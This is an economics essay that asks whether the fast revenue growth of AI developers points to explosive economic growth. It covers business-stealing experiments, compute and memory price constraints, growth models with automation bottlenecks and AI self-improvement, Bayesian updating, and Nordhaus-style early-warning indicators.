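In 2006 India changed which small firms could receive subsidies. *Equilibrium Effects of Firm Subsidies* (Rotemberg 2019) found that the sales of newly eligible firms grew by about 35 per cent. Losses at competing firms cancelled almost all of this gain for products with little international trade, but competitors lost little when products were traded more. The newly eligible firms had been making unusually good use of their inputs, so expanding them still raised aggregate productivity by 1 to 2 per cent.

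The result for traded products is less reassuring than it looks, because when an Indian firm takes sales from a foreign one, Indian output rises but the Indian data don't include the foreign firm's loss. AI developers also sell across borders, so their growth could raise American output without raising world output by as much.

Cai and Szeidl (*Indirect Effects of Access to Finance*, 2022) measured business stealing in an experiment with a bank that was introducing a loan without collateral in a Chinese city. They studied 3,173 shops and service firms, which had nine employees on average. The city has 78 specialised markets, such as one for building materials. In 37 of them, loan officers visited a random 80 per cent of firms every month for a year to explain the loan and help with applications. They visited half the firms in another 10 markets and none in the remaining 31.

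The visits raised a firm's sales by about 10 per cent. If all of a firm's competitors received visits, its own sales fell by about 8 per cent. Comparing only visited and unvisited firms in the same market would have shown the 10 per cent gain but missed this loss. Together, the two estimates imply that sales across a market where 80 per cent of firms were visited rose by only about 1 per cent. A direct estimate for whole markets is too imprecise to rule out a gain of up to about 14 per cent if every firm received visits.

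Cai and Szeidl also estimated the yearly return on the borrowed money and who received it.

| | Return per year |
|---|---|
| Borrowers and the bank | 74% |
| Competitors | −56 points |
| Consumers | +42 points |
| Everyone together | 60% |

The 74 per cent is close to the returns that de Mel and colleagues measured in Sri Lanka. Cai and Szeidl suggest that business stealing helps explain why such returns are so high. A shop that becomes slightly better than its neighbours can win many of their customers. The published version, Cai and Szeidl (2024), also reports gains and losses of similar size among firms.

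Many companies switch work between OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of each developer's growth in a given quarter is probably the other's loss. But both grew rapidly between 2023 and 2025, so neither can have grown mainly at the other's expense. Any large losses would more likely fall on software companies, outsourcing firms and others that used to do the same work.

### Competition for chips, memory and power

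Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, whose authors both have posts at the AI company micro1, describe the supply of compute with the formula

X = κp^η

X is the compute that all firms use, p is its price, κ is the scale of the infrastructure, and η is the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. One small firm can ignore this formula and buy at the market price. But if η is 1, all firms together have to pay twice the price to get twice the compute, so their total bill quadruples. Over several years, companies build more chip factories and power plants, which raises κ and lets firms get more compute at a given price.

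In 2026 the supply of memory chips was tightly limited. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory in servers, computers and phones, reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter, 369 per cent more than a year earlier. The quantity of memory shipped rose by only about 4 per cent in the quarter. Shipments of phones and personal computers fell by about 20 per cent, so the building of data centres held back other industries.

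TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud providers will increase their capital spending by 98 per cent in 2026 and by another 50 per cent in 2027. It also forecasts that memory will account for 47 per cent of that spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and electrical equipment, will fall by about 9 per cent in 2027. The providers might then buy no more processors than in 2026, even though their total spending would rise by half.

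Chip rents rose too. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that renting an H200, a slightly newer chip than the H100, cost 160 per cent more in October 2026 than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud provider Nebius raised its hourly H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. The same shortage made Anthropic's short-term compute more expensive.

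Power can be a harder limit than chips, because firms cannot buy extra capacity at any price where a grid operator has stopped connecting data centres, as has happened around Dublin. They can build elsewhere, but those sites need power and equipment too.

### Revenue that is another firm's cost

GDP counts each firm's value added, which is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms to produce its service. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion and its compute expense was $9.9 billion, so its value added was at most $7.1 billion. Much of the compute expense is revenue for cloud companies, which pay chipmakers and electricity suppliers, so adding up all these companies' sales counts some dollars several times.

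How much an AI firm's sales add to total output also depends on how its customers use the service. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million for an AI service, saves $1 million on temporary lawyers and charges its clients the same as before. AI revenue rises by $1 million, but the law firm produces no more than it did. Total output rises only by what the temporary lawyers add to their next employers' output. If the lawyers stay unemployed, it doesn't rise at all.

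### Gains that the seller does not collect

Firm revenue can also understate the economy's gain, because it leaves out any benefit to customers beyond what they pay. In the Chinese experiment, borrowers renovated their shops, introduced new products and charged about 5 per cent less. After subtracting competitors' losses, firms and the bank together earned about 18 per cent a year on the loans, while consumers gained more than twice that. Cai and Szeidl inferred the consumers' gain from a model of how readily shoppers switch between shops, so its size is less certain than the effect on sales.

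Some neighbours gained too. A shop's sales rose by about 17 per cent if all the closest shops selling different products received visits, apparently because better shops brought more people to the area. Firms also learned about the loan from others. Cai and Szeidl contrast their results with an experiment by McKenzie and Puerto in Kenya, in which business training did not harm untrained competitors. They suggest that the trained owners spent some of their extra income in the same local market, which helped make up for any sales they took from competitors.

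India also saw gains across whole areas. The government had reserved some products for small firms for decades, then lifted these restrictions at different times for different products. *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (2017) found that employment and output grew faster in districts where the change affected more of local industry. New firms and firms that the size limits had held back drove the growth. These district totals include losses at local competitors, but a district could still have grown by taking business from other districts.

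Sellers of an innovation can capture very little of its value. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2 per cent of the total value of their innovations as profit between 1948 and 2001. Most of the benefit went to customers because competitors copied the innovations or forced prices down. AI developers also learn from one another, which probably explains some of the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured.

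Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated consumers' gains from AI directly in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. They asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which implies a benefit of about $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion of revenue for the main sellers. People may find it hard to put a price on a service they mostly use free, but even if their answers were five times too high, the benefit would still have exceeded the revenue.

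Beraja and Talamàs estimate how much the economy could gain if a technology like AI helped young firms learn faster. If firms learned immediately what normally takes five years, US output would be 22 per cent higher. If they also had the experience of the oldest businesses, output would roughly double. Both figures are one-off rises in the level of output, and both assume an imaginary technology that speeds up learning perfectly. Still, they show that the gain to the economy could come from more firms surviving, which would not appear in any AI developer's revenue.

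Economists define explosive growth by measured output, so only some of these gains would contribute to it. An AI service that lets a factory produce more from the same inputs adds to GDP, even if the developer receives little of the benefit, but a free chatbot that saves someone an hour of leisure time does not. The gains also have to keep growing. If customers always gain $10 for every dollar of AI revenue, their gains grow at the same rate as revenue and stop growing when revenue does.

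### Fast-growing firms in slow-growing economies

Amazon and Google are useful comparisons because each grew extremely fast for a decade. The revenue figures come from their annual reports, and the growth rates are averages of official US figures, adjusted for inflation.

| Firm | Revenue at start | Revenue at end | Firm's growth per year | US growth per year | US growth in the previous ten years |
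|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 1997 to 2007 | $148 million | $14.8 billion | 59% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Google, 2001 to 2011 | $86 million | $37.9 billion | 84% | 1.8% | 3.5% |

Amazon's revenue grew 100-fold while the US economy grew at the same rate as before. Google's grew more than 400-fold during a decade of slower national growth, which included the financial crisis. Either firm could still have affected the economy. Between 1997 and 2007, annual US GDP rose by almost $6 trillion before adjusting for inflation, and Amazon's added revenue was about 0.25 per cent of that. Even if all of Amazon's growth had been new output, it would have been too small to notice in the national figures.

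A similar contrast appeared across many firms as computers spread. According to Esposito and Zhang, new American employers added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998. Existing firms lost a net 0.96 million or so a year, so employment rose by only 1.80 million. New firms probably didn't cause all of those losses, but counting only the new firms would have overstated job growth by more than half.

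### AI revenue and American GDP

Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Sacra put its annualized revenue at $80 billion by the end of October. OpenAI's revenue would reach $53 billion to $63 billion if it kept pace with the company's power capacity. Together, that is roughly $140 billion, or about 0.4 per cent of a US GDP of around $32 trillion. The two companies contribute less than this to GDP, because some of their revenue covers inputs bought from other firms.

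The *increase* in revenue matters more for growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $15.6 billion in the year to the third quarter, or about $62 billion at an annual rate. If all of that had been new American output, it would have added 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. GDP growth of 30 per cent would add about $9.6 trillion in a year, around 150 times as much. Even if each dollar of Anthropic's added revenue had come with another $10 of measured output for other people and firms, the total gain would be about 2 per cent of GDP.

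AI revenue could still have a large effect later, even though its share of the economy is small now. If $140 billion of revenue doubled every year and the rest of the economy stood still, AI revenue would reach more than a quarter of today's GDP after six doublings, and the next doubling alone would add almost 30 per cent. But at that scale AI developers could no longer grow mainly by taking business, chips and staff from everyone else, so they would have to keep adding new output. Their growth up to 2026 provides very little evidence about whether they could.

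### Measurements for whole industries

The regression for individual firms needs another term to capture what happens to competitors:

g_R(i,t) = β g_C(i,t) + δ g_rivals(i,t) + other terms

The new variable, g_rivals, is the average growth of competitors' compute, and δ is its effect. For simplicity, the equation leaves out the lag and the allowance for firm size used earlier. If every firm in the industry increases its compute by 1 per cent, industry revenue rises by about β + δ per cent. Studies that compare firms within one industry estimate only β. In the Chinese experiment, the equivalent of δ cancelled nearly all of β.

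A compute lottery could estimate δ in the same way if the organisers varied the share of winners between groups of competing firms. They might award compute to 80 per cent of start-ups selling legal software, 50 per cent of those selling accounting software and none of those selling translation. The lottery would need dozens of groups, randomly assigned to different shares, because three industries could easily grow at different rates for other reasons.

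To capture gains and losses further along the supply chain, statistical agencies would have to measure value added at AI developers, their suppliers and their customers, using quality-adjusted prices. The customers' figures are the most important. If industries that use a lot of AI start to produce much more from the same labour and other inputs, while competing industries don't shrink by a similar amount, the gain is probably real. Comparisons should include foreign competitors, since explosive growth concerns the world economy.

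Industry statistics also need to separate the quantity of compute from its price. A good series would record the processors, memory capacity and megawatts in use, along with the prices buyers paid, because advertised prices can be misleading. In mid-October 2026 the typical advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The fourth premise would have strong support if an industry's value added, measured this way, rose roughly in proportion to its compute over a tenfold increase, without matching losses in other industries.

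## What explosive growth requires beyond constant returns

Suppose an industry passed that test and its value added rose in proportion to its compute. Under the fifth premise, an economy where this holds in every industry is entering explosive growth. Whether that follows depends on how much the economy reinvests, how long its capital lasts and whether its technology keeps improving.

### Growth from reinvestment

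Take the production function Y = A K^a L^(1-a) again, with a workforce L that stays the same size. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and loses a share d of its capital each year, its capital grows at the rate

g = s A (L/K)^(1-a) − d

When a is below 1, L/K falls as capital accumulates, so growth fades until reinvestment only replaces the capital that wears out. When a is 1, labour drops out of the formula and growth is constant at sA − d. Growth then speeds up only if A also rises or a goes above 1.

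The table shows how fast output grows in an economy that reinvests 20 per cent of its output and loses 5 per cent of its capital each year. In every row, each dollar of capital initially produces $1.75 of output a year, so capital grows by 30 per cent in the first year.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.4, A constant | 11% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| a = 0.9, A constant | 27% | 24% | 21% | 16% |
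| a = 1, A constant | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| a = 1, A rising 3% a year | 34% | 38% | 45% | 61% |
| a = 1.1, A constant | 33% | 38% | 45% | 71% |

Constant returns alone therefore give steady growth. The rate in the table reaches the 30 per cent threshold only because capital in this economy is extremely productive. Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure of about $70 trillion for the American capital stock, which was nearly three times annual output at the time. With that ratio of capital to output, and the same s and d, constant returns would give growth of about 2 per cent.

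Chips make the threshold harder to reach because they go out of date much faster than buildings. If the economy lost 30 per cent of its capital a year, as it might if that capital were mostly chips, growth in the third row would drop from 30 per cent to 5. Each dollar of capital would have to produce $3 a year to bring growth back to 30 per cent. At $1 a year the economy would shrink, even without diminishing returns. Better chips would offset some of this, because improvement has the same effect as a rising A.

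When a is below 1 and technology keeps improving, growth doesn't fade to zero but settles in the long run at the growth rate of A divided by 1 − a. In American business, A grew by about 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). At that rate, long-run growth would be 2 per cent a year if a were 0.4, close to what rich countries have had. It would be 12 per cent if a were 0.9 and 30 per cent if a were 0.96. But an economy starting from today's ratio of output to capital would take more than two centuries to get close to 30 per cent.

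### How automation could raise the exponent

When machines take over work that needs people today, reinvestment can expand that part of production too, which raises the exponent a. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, write this as a = 0.4 + 0.6f, where f is the share of production tasks that AI performs. Automating half the tasks raises a to 0.7, and automating all of them raises it to 1.

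Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, models the end point of this process, where AI has taken over all the work that growth depends on and output grows in line with compute. People may still do other work, but it no longer limits the economy. This result depends on the assumption that a finite amount of compute can do every essential task, and it doesn't establish how fast compute itself can grow.

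Erdil and Besiroglu use a model with constant returns and no technological progress to show that this rate could be very high. Firms in the model can buy AI workers as well as machines. Growth exceeds 30 per cent if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7) to build, where s is the share of output saved. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, saving 20 per cent of output is enough to reach 30 per cent growth.

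They also assume that capital depreciates at well below 30 per cent a year, which may be too low for chips. If all capital depreciates at 10 per cent a year and the economy only just reaches 30 per cent growth, then in their model raising the rate for AI systems alone to 30 per cent would cut growth to about 17 per cent. Lowering the cost of an AI worker from $15,000 to $10,000 would bring growth back to 30 per cent, so fast depreciation is a smaller problem for the argument than the assumption that AI can replace a person in any job.

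### Tasks that are hard to automate

The main objection is that a few tasks AI cannot do may hold back everything else. If a builder can design a house in a second but still needs a month to wire it, better design software won't get the house finished much sooner. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) includes this idea in a growth model. As Jones and Tonetti describe it, the model takes the pace of automation as given and holds the productivity of machines and people at each task constant. In the model, bottlenecks can keep growth modest as long as some tasks need people, but growth can explode if AI automates all of production and all of research.

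How much the remaining tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If σ is below 1, unlimited output of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share m of national income, while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. Total output would multiply by

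(1 / (1 − m))^(σ / (1 − σ))

They set σ at 0.3, partly because most studies find that capital and labour substitute poorly for each other. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that combines AI development, automation and economic growth, uses a value equivalent to about 0.61. The table applies the formula to both values.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Output multiplies by, σ = 0.3 | Output multiplies by, σ = 0.61 |
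|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Cognitive work (a third of income) | 1.19 | 1.87 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 100 |

These are one-off rises in the level of output. Once 95 per cent of tasks were automated, the economy would grow only as fast as people got better at the other 5 per cent. Growth could still look explosive during the rise, since a 3.6-fold increase over five years is growth of 29 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu list a burst of automation like this as a separate route to explosive growth, and accept that it might be temporary.

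GATE produces high growth long before automation is complete. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and 30 per cent a year once it can do 50 to 70 per cent. GATE's higher σ contributes to this. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited automation of 30 per cent of the economy raises output by 73 per cent at GATE's σ, or 20 per cent a year if spread over three years, but by only 17 per cent at σ = 0.3. However, Potlogea and Ho say that growth usually still accelerates a lot under much stricter bottlenecks, so the rapid growth of AI labour in their model must matter too.

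The rapid growth in GATE comes from enormous investment. The model implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, while OpenAI's Stargate project, a plan to build data centres, came to $500 billion. With its default settings, it also predicted 23 per cent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. When the model includes cautious investors, a gap between what AI earns and what its developers receive, and workers who can't change tasks, growth falls to 12 per cent a year at the point where AI can do 40 per cent of tasks. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation. GATE is therefore more useful as evidence that partial automation could matter a lot than as a forecast of when it will.

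Jones and Tonetti find a much slower acceleration. If AI continues the automation of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last hard tasks. Jones (2026) also concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after AI has automated the vast majority of these limiting tasks.

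Jones and Tonetti's history of automation is less reliable than the model built on it. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, and calculated from its answers that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what its answers implied, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

They have simpler evidence for a low σ. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent while computing power kept growing enormously. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have kept rising. These data describe machines that did a limited range of tasks, so they don't rule out a different result for AI that can keep taking on new tasks.

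### AI that improves AI

An economy can also accelerate while returns to capital diminish, if part of its output goes into research that raises A. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A K^β, where K now includes AI workers. Research gets harder as technology advances, and they measure how far extra research still pays off by a ratio r. Growth accelerates if

r + β > 1

They take r to be about 0.32 for the American economy, from work by Bloom and colleagues, so β only has to exceed 0.68. An economy with β at 0.7 would have clearly diminishing returns to capital and would still accelerate. This requires AI to do both the research and the production. Today research needs people, and population doesn't grow with output. For most of history it did, and Davidson notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year but only a few hundred more to reach 3 per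 cent.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues separate the research that improves software, computer hardware and the rest of technology. In their calibration, growth explodes if

f_Y + f_S + 5 f_H + 0.5 f_A > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs in one activity: goods production (f_Y), software research (f_S), hardware research (f_H) or all other research (f_A). Hardware has a weight of 5 because chip research has historically had such high returns. Automating all of software research, or a little over 13 per cent of the tasks in each of the four activities, would bring the economy just to the threshold. In a later simulation, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that automating all of software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in the other activities leads to infinite output within six years.

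The threshold is this low because the formula leaves out bottlenecks. It sets σ to 1, so enough AI work can make up for any shortage of human work. According to a column in World Commerce Review on the same research, hard-to-automate tasks would make AI-driven growth trail off unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough to compensate. The column adds that the acceleration might take many decades in an economy only just past the threshold.

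For AI research alone, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that existing data can roughly test, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI's capabilities would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. The loop is strong enough if the product of these quantities exceeds 1:

- The return to research, meaning growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less compute to train an equally capable model. The paper assumes that both have tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.
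- The proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests.
- The number of points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold, which is about 6.5.

One more point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit to engineers was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so the product is roughly 0.6. On this estimate, published in September 2026, the loop amplifies progress but can't yet sustain an acceleration without more people or compute.

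The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions and covers only part of research. METR, which measures AI capabilities, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But an average over 16 points doesn't show any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

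The return to research is just as uncertain. The paper lists another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of training, improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold only 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

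Even a loop that starts above the threshold might later fall below it. A computing routine that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double that efficiency, however good the AI. Many better algorithms may also show their full benefit only in larger models, so progress could stall if compute stopped growing. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates leave unsettled whether AI researchers would run short of compute for experiments. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding AI agents and compute to a problem brings more repetition and waste, and predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

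Faster AI research also does not necessarily mean faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a test, from broad capabilities that raise output across the economy. AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms while remaining poor at much of the work in a hospital or on a building site. Mathematics and software might then advance very quickly while the rest of the economy grew at close to its old rate.

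The framework also connects this loop to the revenue of a single developer. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips to train still better models. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6 and revenue responds to training compute with an elasticity of 0.5, the total is 1.1. Because this exceeds 1, the firm could accelerate even though neither loop would be enough on its own. This assumes that the firm can buy more chips without raising their price, which all firms together can't do.

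### What a positive result for firms would be worth

Revenue that rises in proportion to compute is neither necessary nor sufficient for explosive growth. Growth could explode without it if research raised A fast enough to make up for diminishing returns, or if competition pushed AI prices down while output soared. Constant returns can also go with growth of 2 per cent, or with an economy held back by the work AI can't do.

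The pattern could still be evidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change somebody's mind:

odds after = odds before × P(pattern if growth will explode) / P(pattern if it won't)

Suppose someone gives a 5 per cent chance that explosive growth begins within ten years, which is odds of 5 to 95. Suppose also that leading AI developers' revenue would rise in step with compute in 80 per cent of cases if explosive growth was coming, and in 50 per cent if it wasn't. Seeing this pattern would multiply the odds by 80/50, or 1.6, and raise the probability from 5 to 7.8 per cent.

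The 50 per cent is a guess, but a much lower number would be hard to defend, because unmet demand, improving products and reinvested revenue can all produce the pattern in an ordinary technology boom. In the late 1990s, computers' share of income was rising and Amazon was growing very fast, but explosive economic growth did not follow. Finding the pattern at both OpenAI and Anthropic adds little evidence, because the same boom contributed to growth at both companies.

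A compute lottery whose results met the conditions for non-diminishing returns would be much better evidence, since it would exclude most of these explanations. If that result had a 60 per cent chance of occurring when an explosion was coming and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, it would multiply the odds of an explosion by 6. The table shows how both kinds of evidence would affect the views of people with different starting odds.

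| Chance of explosive growth within ten years, before | After the pattern in company accounts | After a successful compute lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 24% |
| 20% | 29% | 60% |

All of these numbers are illustrative, and published forecasts don't provide an initial estimate for a ten-year period. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. They report that Davidson's figure for this century was 30 per cent, on the condition that someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. Davidson cites a survey in which every economist thought it 90 per cent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100, though they weren't asked about advanced AI.

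Under the same assumptions, a lottery that failed to show non-diminishing returns would lower a 5 per cent chance of explosive growth to about 2.3 per cent. The chance wouldn't fall close to zero, because AI research could still cause explosive growth even if compute had diminishing returns in the economy.

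## Indicators proposed as early warnings

Getting an answer from a compute lottery would take at least three years. New figures come out continually from statistical agencies and financial markets, and economists have proposed some of these as early-warning indicators, quantities that should move before explosive growth or as it starts. A good indicator moves early and seldom moves for other reasons, but it is hard to find one that does both.

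### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus took his tests from a growth model with two inputs, labour and "information capital", which includes computers and software. In his main simulation, the workforce is constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, so capital can replace labour fairly easily. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. In year 80, wages rise at an annual rate of 200 per cent, even though nearly all income goes to capital by then. Explosive growth can therefore occur without falling wages.

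The table gives the results from his revision of January 2017, which uses American data up to about 2015.

| Test | Why it should hold | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Otherwise scarce labour holds back output | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Fast-improving capital makes up more and more of the inputs | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
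| Capital share rises | Machines do more of the work | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and almost 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
| Ratio of capital to output rises ever faster | Information capital grows faster than output | It has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Firms put their money into what improves fastest | Rising, mainly through intellectual property, while the share of computers and similar equipment fell recently | Positive |
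| Productivity surges in industries outside information technology | Improvements in computers that statisticians miss should show up in the industries that use them | No broad surge by 2014 | Negative |

In a paper whose final version was published in 2021, Nordhaus defines the singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, growth exceeds that rate when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. At the pace since 2000, the American share would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, because four of his six tests were negative or ambiguous and the other two implied a distant date.

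He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that technology makes cheaper, which would raise growth without any change in how firms produce. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 per cent a year.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as rejected and challenges readers to find a simple singularity model that fits the data better. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks an acceleration had already begun by 2015. It is a weaker objection to models in which growth accelerates because AI takes over research, since these don't predict that any of the six quantities would move before AI could do research.

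### What past figures can miss

All six tests use data from an economy in which people still did most of the work. If growth accelerates only after machines pass some threshold, data from before that point may look normal.

In Jones and Tonetti's formula for bottlenecks, suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, and machines take over a further 1.67 per cent of all tasks each year and do them at no cost. After 20 years, machines do a third of all tasks, which has added a little under 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. After 57 years they do 95 per cent, and output then doubles in less than two and a half years. Because the pace of automation never changed, an economist who extrapolated from the first 20 years would not have predicted this acceleration. The capital share would not have revealed it either, because machines that do a task for free earn no income for their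 owners.

Phil Trammell, an economist on the team behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, makes a similar criticism in *Economics of AI*, an Epoch AI interview. He compares Nordhaus's method to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window. But he still thinks the method is useful, because people should change their minds if all the indicators move slightly in the same direction. He thinks the indicators would be very late only if AI first improved itself through software research and then affected the rest of the economy all at once. If automation spread through the economy gradually, they could give warning well in advance.

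This reply seems right, but the case in which the indicators fail is also one of the main routes to explosive growth. Flat readings can therefore be evidence against a gradual acceleration, but they provide little evidence about a sudden one.

### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has turned Nordhaus's one-off tests into a set of 12 US indicators that it updates monthly. It kept productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and unmeasured productivity because the standard accounts exclude it by definition. The Lab hopes to add unmeasured productivity later from its project on the benefits that GDP misses.

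It dropped the capital-to-output ratio for a more interesting reason, which is that nobody can be sure which way the ratio should move. Nordhaus expects it to rise. The Lab agrees that some kinds of capital may multiply before automation raises output much, but expects each unit of capital to produce more and more once growth is under way, which would make the ratio fall. The arithmetic of reinvestment supports the Lab. If an economy reinvests a share s of its output, loses a share d of its capital a year and grows at a steady rate g, then

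capital / output = s / (g + d)

If people invest 20 per cent of output and capital depreciates by 5 per cent a year, the ratio of capital to output is 2.5 when growth is 3 per cent and about 0.57 when growth is 30 per cent. Keeping it at 2.5 with 30 per cent growth would require investing 87.5 per cent of output. Part of the disagreement is about units, because Nordhaus measures capital by what it can do, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two chips. But even by that measure, the ratio stops rising in his model once capital accounts for nearly all production.

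The Lab scores each indicator in four steps:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data from about 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of one high reading to follow another.
2. It simulates many alternative histories with the same trend and similar fluctuations, and fits a new trend to each, because the true trend is uncertain.
3. It simulates values after 2019 as if the trend had gone flat in 2010.
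4. It compares the indicator's latest one-year average with these simulated values. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at the 95th or above as strong evidence. Anything else is neutral.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note published in June, reports two indicators with strong evidence, three with mild evidence and seven neutral ones as of May. By 1 July, real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild, bringing the counts to two strong, four mild and six neutral. The Lab found no decisive evidence on either date.

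| Indicator | June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth of labour productivity | Neutral | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital share | Strong | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral | Neutral |
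| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Strong | Strong |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Mild |

The cut-offs produce some false alarms by design. If all 12 indicators had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, about two or three would score mild or strong at any time. The actual count of six is clearly higher, but several of the indicators overlap, so they aren't six separate pieces of evidence.

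The flat trend after 2010 matters more. An indicator that has risen by 0.3 points a year since the 1990s, and usually stays within 1.5 points of its trend, would be nearly five points above its 2010 level by 2026. It would score as strong evidence even though its trend had not changed. The Lab counts the persistence of a trend as evidence, so it chose this rule deliberately. But its notes on both of the strong indicators describe a historical upward trend that continues "without signs of abatement", so neither score depends on any acceleration since modern AI appeared. Electricity generation has increased only slightly, but more recently.

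This also explains why Trammell's remarks in the interview seem to contradict the tracker. He said that he had updated Nordhaus's figures and found them all as flat as before, but he was checking for a break from the past, whereas the tracker measures how far they have moved since 2010.

In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) compiled its own set of public data series on the AI buildout. It found limited signs that AI had broadly transformed national output and employment, with real effects concentrated in certain parts of the economy.

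### A capital share that was already rising

Of the proposed indicators, the capital share follows most directly from theory, since full automation would push it towards 100 per cent. Trammell calls it the most robust of Nordhaus's tests. But the share began rising long before language models were commercially available, so AI can't have caused most of the increase.

Even if all of the roughly $140 billion in annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic were capital income and had come out of wages, the American capital share would have risen by only about 0.4 percentage points. The trend that Nordhaus measured adds that much in a single year.

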